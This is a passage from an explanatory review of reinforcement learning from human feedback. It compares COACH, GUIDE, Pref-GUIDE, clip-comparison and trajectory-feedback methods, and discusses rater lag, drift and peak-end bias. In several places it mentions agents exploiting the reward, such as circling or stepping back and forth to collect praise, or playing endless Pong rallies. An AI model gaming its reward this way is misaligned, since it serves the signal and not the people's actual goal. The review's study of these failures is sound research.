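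Their alternative, Episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies the feedback at step t by γ to the power t. If γ is 0.9, feedback at step 10 counts about a third as much as feedback at the start. E-COACH also clears its trace at the start of each episode and doesn't decay it during the episode, so every rating affects all the earlier steps of that episode equally.

Crediting so many steps does no systematic harm when the feedback is an advantage. Later advantages average zero whatever the agent did before, so they add noise to an early step's credit but don't bias it. This doesn't hold for real trainers who keep praising a dog that already behaves perfectly, because their feedback averages above zero. The extra praise would credit every earlier step, including any that only made the episode longer.

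Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, but for policy feedback the proof relies on correct steps earning approval forever. If the episode ends at the goal, an agent with a high γ could collect more approval by stepping back and forth, the same problem Knox and Stone found with human praise. This did not happen in Shah and colleagues' simulations, where E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback, but they did not test the algorithm with human trainers.

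### A peak bias without a person

Eligibility traces are a kind of memory, and they may introduce distortions of their own. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) simulated a program that learned the value of two paths, each ten steps long. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The peaked path gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81.

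A small neural network estimated these values over 1,000 episodes. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5, it estimated a higher value for the path with the peak than for the steady one. Veselý and colleagues explain that an unusually large reward causes a large error, which changes many of the network's shared weights at once. The bias disappeared when they used RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large changes.

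The researchers present this as an explanation of the peak-end rule in people, which goes well beyond the evidence. The experiment included no human ratings or memories. They set every reward, and only the program's estimate could be biased.

The position of the peak may also matter more than its size. The version of the trace they used gives later steps much less weight. Even with a λ of 0.5, the tenth step counts only about 1/500 as much as the first, so the end of the path can hardly have had much influence. A network that had learned mainly about the early steps would prefer the path with the peak, because that path has yielded 10 after three steps and the steady path only 6. Moving the peak to the eighth step would help show which explanation is right.

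The result does not transfer directly to COACH, which learns a policy without estimating values. But a +4 press changes COACH's policy four times as much as a +1 press at the same moment, even before counting its longer trace, so a few intense reactions could outweigh many mild ones. Even if an engineer collects ratings live to keep memory from overweighting intense moments, the learning algorithm could overweight them again. Deep COACH already uses RMSprop, which may reduce this risk.

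No training method, however, can stop a trainer's standard from changing. People who rated the virtual dogs judged each step immediately, but they still compared it with what the dog had done before. In the 13-day experiment, their ratings of correct steps fell as the dog became perfect, so someone who saw only those ratings might have thought it was getting worse. Live ratings of a learning agent are therefore hard to compare across a session without a record of how the agent usually behaved at the time. Even such a record may not be enough, because the 50 people in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) often gave nearly identical behaviour very different ratings at different moments.

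## GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE: fifty people rating agents continuously

People who train an agent with TAMER or COACH give feedback when they choose to, while those using GUIDE, a newer method, give it constantly. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to watch an agent learn while hovering a mouse over an on-screen scale from −1 to 1. The program records a rating each time the agent makes a decision, about twice a second, so ten minutes of training produces roughly 1,200 ratings.

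The trainers were new to the method and to the three games they taught. In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball and when and which way to steer it. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze, each part of which stays dark until the agent gets close. In Hide-and-Seek, it chases an opponent that runs away when it comes near. Episodes of both maze games last at most 15 seconds. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the treasure or catching the opponent and loses 1 point for every step.

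### Adding ratings to the game's own reward

TAMER ignores the game's reward and maximises the predicted human feedback instead, which the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classes as reward replacement. GUIDE adds the two together:

$$r_t = f_t + e_t$$

Here f is the trainer's rating of step t and e is the game's reward. DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then maximises the total over time, with a discount factor of 0.99.

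In Knox and Stone's experiments, agents that added up human praise with the same discount factor often went round in circles collecting it. GUIDE's maze games happen to prevent this because each step subtracts 1 point and the highest rating is +1, so an agent that wandered about would earn nothing even if it always got the top rating. A game of Bowling always has ten rolls, so the agent can't prolong it. The problem could occur in a game with neither a step penalty nor a fixed length.

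While the trainer is rating, a neural network learns to predict her ratings from what the agent sees and does. She leaves after ten minutes, and the network takes her place for another ten. In the Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), a Duke University announcement, laboratory director Boyuan Chen argues that a coach can be worse at the game than its student, because judging whether someone is getting better is much easier than mastering the task. That is plausible, but it also points to a weakness, since the network, like TAMER's reward model, cannot allow for a trainer whose standard changes as the agent improves.

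### Thirty points or thirty percent?

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with several other programs, which learned from different information.

| Program | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| DDPG and SAC (ordinary reinforcement learning) | The game's reward |
| A version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions | A trainer's positive and negative clicks |
| GUIDE | The game's reward and a trainer's continuous ratings |
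| DDPG with extra reward (maze games only) | The game's reward and an expert's formula that rewards exploring and approaching the target |

In Bowling, GUIDE did only slightly better than DDPG. In the maze games, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate up to 30 percent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. If ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 50 of 100 mazes, a 30 percent increase would mean 65 successes, while an increase of 30 percentage points would mean 80.

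GUIDE doesn't specify whether its 30 percent figure is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but points seems more likely. The same paragraph of the paper gives GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER as 50 percent and then as up to 40 points. These figures fit together most easily if both are points, with 50 describing the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests and 40 describing all 50 trainers. Either way, "up to" means that 30 is the largest gap, not the average. The Pratt School of Engineering announcement gives the 30 percent as a gain over other human-guided methods, but the paper gives it as a gain over ordinary reinforcement learning.

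The comparison with DDPG is good evidence that the trainers helped, because GUIDE uses the same algorithm and adds their ratings. They seem to have helped partly by encouraging exploration. After two minutes of feedback from the 15 top scorers, agents in Find Treasure were uncovering the maze faster than DDPG agents, which caught up later.

GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER is harder to interpret because Deep TAMER's agents learned only from clicks, without the game's reward. The lead may therefore have little to do with continuous rating. A fairer test would add the clicks to the game's reward, as GUIDE does with its ratings.

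It is also unclear how much the stand-in network contributed. Zhang and colleagues show that its ratings look sensible on episodes it had not seen. Measuring its effect would also require agents that lost their trainer after ten minutes and continued with the game's reward alone.

### One delay for every trainer

GUIDE corrects for lag by matching each rating to what the agent was doing two seconds earlier in Bowling and one second earlier in the maze games. Deep TAMER instead spreads each click over its usual window in Bowling and a shorter one, from 0.2 to 1 second, in the mazes. GUIDE's fixed shift is simpler and suits someone who rates continuously.

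The researchers chose the delays after trying the tasks themselves. They knew how the program would use their ratings, so they may have reacted faster or more steadily than the 50 newcomers. If a trainer in Hide-and-Seek takes two seconds to respond and the program allows for only one, each of her ratings is applied two decisions too late.

Trainers with faster reflexes tended to produce better Hide-and-Seek agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quicker responses matched the ratings more accurately to the right actions.

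Setting the delay separately for each person might remove some of that disadvantage. The researchers had already timed how quickly people clicked when a screen changed colour, but judging a chase takes longer than noticing a colour. Timing people's responses to an obvious event in the game, such as catching the opponent, would calibrate the delay better. Researchers have used laughter in the same way to time people who annotate emotions.

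### Which trainers produced better agents

Before they trained any agents, all 50 people took six short cognitive tests. They had to line up a ball with a target, react to a change of colour, predict where a moving ball would go, recognise rotated shapes, fit shapes together and identify a maze from a video of someone moving through it. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. The two shape tests were the best predictors of agent performance. The relationship was statistically significant, but its strength is unknown because the printed correlation coefficient is greater than 1, which is impossible.

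In *CREW*, a companion study with the Deep TAMER version, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) had 50 people give feedback by clicking positive and negative buttons. The pattern was similar but less consistent. Overall test scores were positively related to the agents' performance in all three games, but significantly only in Find Treasure. Comparing five tests and a total score with three games and a total gives 24 correlations, of which about one would be significant by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion.

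High scorers may also have tried harder. Someone who concentrates on a series of dull tests probably watches an agent closely too. Concentration may matter more with GUIDE than with TAMER, because a GUIDE trainer has no obvious way to stay silent. If she looks away with her mouse resting at 0.6, she seems to approve of everything the agent does. Twenty seconds of this would add about 40 meaningless ratings that the program could not separate from real ones.

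### Turning ratings into comparisons

According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), ratings carry more information than comparisons, but people calibrate ratings poorly, differ more in how they use them and are influenced by the order in which they see things. *Pref-GUIDE*, from the same Duke laboratory as GUIDE, tries to get the benefits of comparisons from ratings people have already given.

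Pref-GUIDE uses the data from GUIDE's 50 trainers and changes only what happens after their sessions. The program takes ten ratings in a row, which cover about five seconds. Each rating belongs to a short segment of three images and the agent's actions. The program compares every rating in this window with every other, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Two ratings count as a tie if they differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, which is 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1.

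Suppose three of the ratings are 0.40, 0.46 and 0.70.

| Pair | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.46 | 0.06 | Tie |
| 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.30 | The segment rated 0.70 is better |
| 0.46 and 0.70 | 0.24 | The segment rated 0.70 is better |

A reward model then learns to give each segment a score, r, that fits these results. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B:

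$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A's score is one higher than B's, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 73 percent. A tie pushes the two scores together, which moves that probability towards 50 percent.

This helps when a trainer becomes stricter. Suppose that five minutes later she rates the same three kinds of behaviour half a point lower, at −0.10, −0.04 and 0.20. The differences between the ratings are unchanged, so the program reaches the same three conclusions. GUIDE's original network, which predicts the ratings themselves, would be trained on both 0.40 and −0.10 for the same kind of behaviour and would probably predict about 0.15.

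Converting ratings into comparisons loses some information. The comparisons record that a segment rated 0.70 beats one rated 0.46 and one rated −0.90, but not that the second gap is much larger. If a trainer holds the mouse at 0.8 for five good seconds and, a minute later, at −0.8 for five bad ones, each window contains only ties. The model can learn which stretch was better only from windows in which her rating changes. Ten ratings produce 45 comparisons, but these contain no new judgments.

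Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the scores. Adding 3 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the trainer's preferences alone can't show whether an ordinary step is worth +1 or −2. To keep an agent from wasting steps in a maze, a designer has to set the zero point some other way, such as with the game's own step penalty.

Comparing nearby moments also makes lag more harmful. Suppose an agent moves towards the treasure for two seconds and then away from it for two seconds. The trainer's rating starts at 0, and she moves the mouse to 0.5 for the approach and −0.5 for the retreat, but she responds two seconds later than the program assumes. The approach is therefore scored 0 and the retreat 0.5, so the program records a preference for moving away from the treasure. A shorter window protects better against changes in the trainer's standards but tolerates less error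 in timing.

### Fifty reward models vote

Comparing nearby ratings does not correct for differences between trainers, whose preferences may range from careful judgments to mostly noise. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore has a second version, which trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. Every model scores pairs of segments from all the trainers' sessions and votes for the segment it rates higher. The average vote becomes the label for that pair, and a final reward model learns from these labels. If 40 of the 50 models rated one segment higher, a simple average would give a label of 0.8, whereas a majority vote would give 1 and hide the disagreement.

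The agents first trained with a person for 5 minutes in Bowling (GUIDE's own paper gives 10) or 10 minutes in the maze games, then continued for 15 or 50 minutes with a reward model. The individual version did better than GUIDE in all three games with feedback from the 15 top scorers, but slightly worse in Find Treasure with feedback from all 50 trainers. Comparisons evidently can't make up for poor feedback, and may even amplify it, because one careless rating enters into many pairs.

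Voting gave the best results in both groups. In the maze games it beat the expert's formula, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit on what GUIDE could achieve. The comparison with the individual version isn't quite even, though, because each agent in that version learns from one person's ten minutes in a maze game, while voting draws on more than eight hours of feedback from all 50 people.

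More data is probably not the whole reason, however. The researchers also trained a single model on everyone's preferences combined. This did better than voting in Bowling but worse in both maze games, where they think conflicting labels from different people interfered with the model's training.

The researchers counted how many of the winning votes came from each group's models, and the counts suggest that low scorers were less of a problem than one might expect.

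| Trainers, by cognitive test score | Share of all trainers | Share of winning votes, Bowling | Share of winning votes, Find Treasure | Share of winning votes, Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 29.0% |

Models from the people with the lowest test scores agreed with the consensus almost as often as models from those with the highest. This fits poorly with the idea that test scores separate good trainers from bad ones. Rates of agreement would also be similar if the models' votes were all random, but then the consensus could hardly have trained such good agents.

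Each person's vote also doesn't have to count equally. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes a method that estimates each trainer's reliability during training and uses it to combine their feedback. The method learned almost as fast as a version that was given each trainer's true reliability, and it could handle trainers who gave deliberately wrong feedback. Such a method might need fewer than 50 people, but nobody seems to have tried it on GUIDE's data.

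### Did the trainers' standards drift?

Pref-GUIDE's design assumes that people change their standards as an agent learns. To support this, the researchers used image-recognition software to map segments by similarity, and found that most trainers had given neighbouring segments very different ratings. They also picked out pairs of nearly identical scenes, at least 100 time steps apart, from one trainer's sessions, and found that the ratings often differed sharply.

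This is strong evidence that feedback is inconsistent, as they say, but weak evidence of drift, because several causes could produce the same result.

| Possible cause | What the ratings of similar scenes should look like |
|---|---|
| The trainer becomes stricter with time | Later ratings are lower, even if the agent hasn't changed |
| Her standard depends on what the agent usually does, as in the COACH experiments | Ratings fall after the agent improves and rise after it gets worse |
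| The program assumes the wrong lag | Ratings fit what happened shortly before the scene |
| She isn't paying attention | Ratings have no consistent direction and stay unchanged for long stretches |

The maps show that the ratings differ, but not whether the later ones are lower. Scenes that image software identifies as similar may also differ in a detail that matters to a person, such as whether the agent has just turned back from a dead end.

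A better argument for drift is that the agents did worse when the researchers removed the five-second window and compared ratings from any point in a session. This suggests that a person's ratings are more comparable when they are close together in time. A standard that depends on the agent's behaviour would explain this better than random lapses in attention, since the agent changes little in five seconds and a lot in ten minutes.

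Separating these causes requires showing people the same behaviour twice. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) did this with 90 online workers, who judged three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half chose "good" or "bad" and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. They rated 200 clips without being told that the last 100 were the same as the first 100. They rated each clip after it ended, so the ratings were retrospective, but each covered only three seconds of behaviour. Neither lag nor improvement in the robot could therefore explain a change in ratings between the two halves.

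| Type of rating | Same answer both times | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes that people choose every answer equally often, which real raters don't. But it shows why exact agreement is a strict test of an 11-point scale. If we ignore small differences, scores were about as consistent as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

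Some people's standards did shift. The distribution of ratings changed significantly between the two halves for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who chose between good and bad. By a looser measure, 48 of the 90 became more generous, 26 became stricter and 16 stayed about the same. Rising expectations therefore can't fully explain the shifts, at least when the agent isn't improving. Yu and colleagues think people may have become more generous because they expected the robot to do well at such a simple task.

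Yu and colleagues also tested ways of correcting scores before using them to train a robot with TAMER. One method compared each score with the average of the last 20 and labelled it good if it was higher and bad if it wasn't. This resembles Pref-GUIDE's window, but it gave the worst results, slightly worse than using the raw scores. One likely reason is that when a robot does everything right for a while, about half of its correct actions score below the recent average and are labelled bad. Pref-GUIDE avoids this because it can record a tie, and because a segment that loses a comparison isn't labelled bad.

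Their own method, STEADY, did best. It sorts scores into a high group and a low group, keeping the groups as far apart as it can, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one of them. The robot could earn between −50 and 14 points, and it averaged 4.2 more with STEADY than with good-or-bad ratings and 5.1 more than with raw scores.

Retrospective ratings can be noisy too. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated whole trajectories and often gave different ratings to trajectories that had earned similar rewards. Agents that learned from these ratings did only slightly worse than agents that learned from noise-free simulated ones, so a good method can tolerate a fair amount of inconsistency. Some inconsistency may arise because people have no stable opinion, rather than because their standards changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*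 (2026) examined cases in which people gave identical chatbot answers different scores, and attributed 57 percent of these cases to the lack of a stable opinion.

Researchers can check for drift in raters' standards by repeating an unchanged item. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. An unchanged idea by a human scored 0.44 points higher in the second wave, so the apparent improvement of 0.29 points in an AI system's ideas was no larger than the shift in the raters' standards. A GUIDE session could include this check by occasionally replaying the same few seconds of an early agent.

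Voting cannot replace such a check. It can offset one trainer's harshness with another's generosity, and these differences can be large. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), where reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent over many months, the two-week period a recording came from explained 1.4 percent of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2 percent. But if all the reviewers become stricter together, their scores fall just as they would if the agent had become worse. The same is true of 50 trainers who all expect more of an agent as it learns.

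## Judging recorded segments after they end

People who train an agent with TAMER, COACH or GUIDE have to watch it as it acts, which becomes impractical when the agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore had people judge short recorded clips while the agent kept practising without anyone watching.

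The rater sees two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one. She can also call them equally good, or say that she can't compare them, in which case the program drops the pair. Both clips have ended by the time she answers, so her judgments are retrospective even though the agent is still training.

A reward model learns from her choices. It predicts a reward r for every step, and the program adds up the rewards in each clip to predict which one she will prefer:

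$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_{A} r}}{e^{\sum_{A} r} + e^{\sum_{B} r}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula that Pref-GUIDE later applied to live ratings, with each clip's score written as a sum over its steps. Christiano and colleagues note that using a plain sum amounts to assuming raters don't care when in the clip something happens.

They also assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. With this assumption, a clip whose total is 5 points higher should win 94.4 percent of comparisons. Without it, the figure would be 99.3 percent, and a single careless answer would count as strong evidence against the reward model.

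| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as learning from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, but the agent never got past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Consistent backflips, landing upright each time |

The backflip is the most striking result because the researchers had no reward formula for it. They gave the feedback themselves in less than an hour. For most of the other tasks, they hired contractors, who averaged three to five seconds per comparison.

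### What the rater is spared

Judging clips removes the problem of lag, because each answer is linked to a specific clip of behaviour. The rater can take a break without approving of anything by accident, and she has little to remember. She also doesn't have to keep a scale constant. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

In the robotics tasks, agents also learned much better from comparisons than from a simulated rater's scores, which were the exact total reward of each clip. Human inconsistency can't explain the difference, since these scores had no errors. Christiano and colleagues think the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

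Later research suggests that people may not find comparing segments easier than rating them. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people watched one short segment at a time, instead of the two needed for a comparison, and gave it a rating such as "good" or "bad". According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants found rating less demanding than comparing and did better at the task.

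Christiano and colleagues chose the length of their clips partly to save time. People needed a while to understand what was happening in a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. The agent learned more per comparison from longer clips than from single frames, but less per frame.

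Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues, who used shorter clips, say they collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, which means each comparison took less than a tenth as long. The tasks also differed, so clip length may not be the only reason.

Short clips can leave out too much context. Christiano and colleagues suggest that confusing clips may explain the failure in Qbert. *STAIR* (2025) still used clips of one or two seconds, labelled by its own authors, who also judged whether two clips came from the same stage of a task. A clip of the laundry robot picking up a shirt is hard to compare with one of it smoothing a sleeve, however well it does both.

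A rater has to keep comparing segments as the agent changes, though she doesn't have to watch everything it does. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only about the agents' early behaviour.

### Which step earned the score?

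When a rater prefers a clip, the program still has to work out which steps made it better. Here is a constructed example. Suppose an agent can take two kinds of step, x and y, and that x is really worth 2 and y is worth 3. One trajectory is x, x, y and another is y, y, x. An accurate judge gives the first a total of 7 and the second a total of 8, so

$$2x + y = 7 \qquad\qquad x + 2y = 8$$

The only solution is x = 2 and y = 3, so two scores for whole trajectories are enough to recover the value of each step.

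Now suppose the judge follows the peak-end rule and averages the best step and the last one.

| Trajectory | Accurate total | Peak-end judgment |
|---|---|---|
| x, x, y | 7 | (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 |
| y, y, x | 8 | (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 |

If the program still treats the scores as totals, it estimates that x is worth about 1.17 and y about 0.67. Both values are too low because the judge gives something like an average. They are also in the wrong order, so the agent will learn to prefer x. The low values alone would do no harm, since the agent only needs the right order to choose the better step.

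Asking for a comparison doesn't solve this. The same judge prefers the sequence x, x, y, and a program that adds up rewards can fit that choice only by giving x a higher value than y.

The damage depends on the order of the steps. If the judge sees two x's and one y in all three possible orders, and two y's and one x in all three, her average scores are 2.67 and 2.83, which give values of about 0.83 for x and 1 for y. The better step, y, again comes out ahead, but by less than it should. In real behaviour, the order of steps rarely varies this evenly. A laundry robot always picks up a shirt before folding it, so a judge who gives extra weight to the ending will always give extra weight to the same part of the job.

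A designer who knew that the judge used the peak-end rule could recover the true values from the two biased scores. If y is the better step, it is both the peak and the end of x, x, y, so y must be 3. The score of 2.5 for the other trajectory then makes x equal to 2. (Assuming that x is the better step leads to x = 2.5 and y = 3.5, which is a contradiction.)

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) takes a similar approach, using reward models that can also depend on earlier events in the trajectory. One proposed use is a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings, which may reflect an unknown mix of biases. These biases are hard to correct for without knowing the mix. In the colonoscopy data, average pain probably predicted later judgments at least as well as the peak and the end did, so a designer who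 corrected for a pure peak-end rule might introduce a new error.

### One score for a whole episode

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, extend the first calculation to agents with many states and actions. After each episode, the agent receives one score, equal to the sum of its rewards. It also knows which states it visited and what it did there. The program estimates the rewards by least squares:

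$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{k} (d_k \cdot r - V_k)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2$$

Here V is the score for episode k, and d is a list of how often the agent took each action in each state. In the example above, the two lists are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The last term keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there are few scores.

This works only if the agent varies its behaviour. If every trajectory contained two x's for each y, a score of 7 for two x's and one y could mean that x is worth 2 and y is worth 3, or that x is worth 3 and y is worth 1. Efroni and colleagues' more practical algorithms therefore add random noise to the estimated rewards before each episode, with more noise where the estimates are less certain. The agent then acts as if the altered rewards were correct, so it tries actions that may be better than they seem.

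Efroni and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses by not yet following the best policy. They prove that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The upper bound on average regret per episode therefore roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

The cost of receiving only one score is in the other factors. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, the guarantees are:

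| Feedback | Regret grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| A reward after every step | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ |
| One total per episode | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ |

For 10 states, 4 actions and 25 steps, the second expression is more than 600 times as large as the first. Both expressions are upper limits that leave out constants, so an agent would not necessarily do 600 times worse. Efroni and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the method that makes their algorithm fast enough to run. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention a 2025 result for the same kind of feedback, with a guarantee close to the best possible.

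Efroni and colleagues also give practical reasons for asking for feedback less often. Someone who has to score every action of a self-driving car may refuse or take too long. They suggest that people testing a website might become impatient with repeated questions and rate the site lower. Such reactivity would be a reason to prefer one score at the end, even if the program then has to do more work.

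### How much to judge at once

A designer can also collect a rating for each segment of an episode, instead of one for every step or one for the whole episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments and find that how much a larger m helps depends on the kind of feedback.

More segments help a great deal if the rater gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose an ordinary basket of laundry is worth 8 to the robot's owner and a better one is worth 10. In Du and colleagues' model, the probability of a thumbs-up is 50 percent when the total reward is zero and rises with the total along an S-shaped curve.

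| What the owner rates | Chance of a thumbs-up, ordinary basket | Chance of a thumbs-up, better basket |
|---|---|---|
| The whole job | 99.97% | 99.995% |
| Each of ten equal parts | 69.0% | 73.1% |

She approves of almost every whole job, so the robot can hardly tell which one was better. Her ratings of the parts differ often enough to be useful. Du and colleagues' upper limit on regret contains the factor

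$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where r_max is the largest possible reward for a step. If the rewards in an episode can add up to at most 10, this factor is about 148 with one segment and 1.6 with ten. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential cost of this kind.

This result depends on the rater's neutral point. If the owner rated baskets against her usual standard of 9, the same formula would give the ordinary basket a 27 percent chance of a thumbs-up and the better one a 73 percent chance. One rating of the whole job would then be quite informative. The virtual-dog experiments suggest that people judge at least partly against what they have come to expect, so the exponential penalty may be smaller with real raters. But their standards would also shift as the agent improved.

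Du and colleagues find that the number of segments hardly matters if the rater instead gives an accurate total for each one. This doesn't mean that seven out of ten for a whole basket is as good as a rating for every fold, because in their model the only errors in a total come from random variation in the rewards themselves. A person who struggles to sum up ten minutes adds her own errors, and the peak-end judge in the example makes errors that more episodes of the same kind would not remove.

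Even accurate totals may not be enough for every kind of learning. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that agents trained on a fixed set of recordings learn less efficiently when each recording has one label instead of a reward for every step. This happens even in a simple task with two actions and no randomness in how the environment responds, because one number replaces all the rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds a fundamental gap between the two kinds of feedback for agents that explore as they learn.

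Liu and colleagues extended Du and colleagues' results to tasks with too many states to list, and let the program choose where to divide each episode. Segments of equal length gave the best guarantee, but they may not be best for human raters. Du and colleagues argue that annotators can easily judge parts of a drive such as crossing an intersection or parking, which rarely last equally long. Ariely and Zauberman's experiments also suggest that the position of a break can change an overall evaluation. The mathematics leaves out both effects because it assumes that a rater judges every segment equally well.

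### When the ending deserves extra weight

A rater who gives extra weight to the end of a clip may have a good reason. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested whether people choose between segments only by the reward each contains. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people's choices still depended on how promising the states were at the start and end of each segment.

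It makes sense to consider where a clip leaves the agent when the action continues afterwards. Suppose a robot takes ten steps in each of two clips, with the same small penalty for every step. It ends one clip beside its goal and the other in a corner. The total penalties are equal, but most people would reasonably prefer the first clip. In the Atari driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. The agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. The agent trained on the score rarely discovered by chance how to pass.

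An end effect in clip comparisons is therefore weak evidence of the peak-end rule. If raters are looking ahead, the reward model should include the value of the final state, but if they are overweighting a vivid last moment, it should give that moment less weight. Complete episodes would help separate these explanations, because raters who know that nothing follows have no future to consider.

### Does replay help?

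Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, tried to reduce peak-end effects by showing videos of two trajectories side by side in an endless loop. There was no time limit, so people could review every part as often as they liked. Both videos played at once, so neither came first.

Bewley and Lecue say only that they aimed to "partially mitigate" the effect. Researchers could test whether looping helps by using videos of trajectories that contain the same steps in different orders. One group would see each video once, and another would see it in a loop. If looping helps, the order should affect the second group's judgments less. Experiments that have done this are hard to find.

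Replay may not be a full remedy. It can help a rater who has forgotten the middle, but she still has to combine everything into one judgment. People followed the peak-end rule even when they judged a stranger's pain ratings and had nothing to remember. *PREFAB* (2026), a method for reducing the work of labelling one's own emotions, cites evidence that the peak-end rule strongly influences retrospective annotations, and notes that peaks and ends are hard to define in a continuous episode with overlapping events. A looped video makes this even harder, because the last thing a rater sees may be the middle of the trajectory.

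Bewley and Lecue combined comparisons from 62 people and used them to train agents on four tasks. The agents learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum, but they didn't learn to reach the food in a maze or to drive a car to a goal reliably.

The researchers mainly blame the way their program assigned credit. It divided each trajectory's estimated score equally among its steps because it couldn't identify which ones mattered. In the maze recordings, most agents that reached the top third went on to the food. The reward model therefore rewarded the whole top third highly, and new agents stopped there without eating. The car always started facing right, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The new agents learned to stay in that corridor, sometimes with the goal behind them.

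Replay can't fix this credit assignment problem, because a rater may know exactly why she preferred a trajectory but have no way to say so. Credit assignment was probably not the whole problem, though, because the same recordings produced good agents for the car and nearly as good ones for the maze when a simulated rater who knew the true reward judged them. The human answers also affected the results, perhaps because of a memory effect, or perhaps only because 62 people disagreed about what good driving looks like.

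Bewley and Lecue also had one person give feedback while agents were learning. At first they stopped collecting comparisons after 100 episodes, and the agents later got worse at the real task. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more of the training largely solved this. Judging recordings of what the agent was currently doing helped here, as it did with the agents that played endless rallies in Pong.

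### Eight people with their own scales

Participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* could also replay clips as often as they liked, but rated them one at a time. They could skip a clip and choose how many grades to use. The eight participants used between 4 and 12 grades.

The method, called R4, uses only the order of each person's grades, so a 6 doesn't have to be twice as good as a 3. It takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and corrects the reward model if this order differs from the rater's. Agents that learned to hop with R4 scored 1,410 on average, compared with 724 for an older method that used the same ratings. This is evidence for the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether people judge better afterwards than live.

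The study is also a poor test of duration neglect. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and stay there. Participants were told that staying close throughout was better than reaching the target several times, which was better than reaching it once and leaving, so they were in effect told to take duration into account. In the hopping task, clips lasted up to 200 steps but ended early if the robot fell, so a longer clip usually meant a better performance. Participants could therefore have given sensible ratings by paying attention only to how each clip ended.

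Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but at most five people completed the workload survey because the researchers added it partway through the study. The low score suggests that rating clips is easy. It doesn't show whether rating clips is easier than rating live or comparing pairs of clips, because nobody used either method with the same robots.

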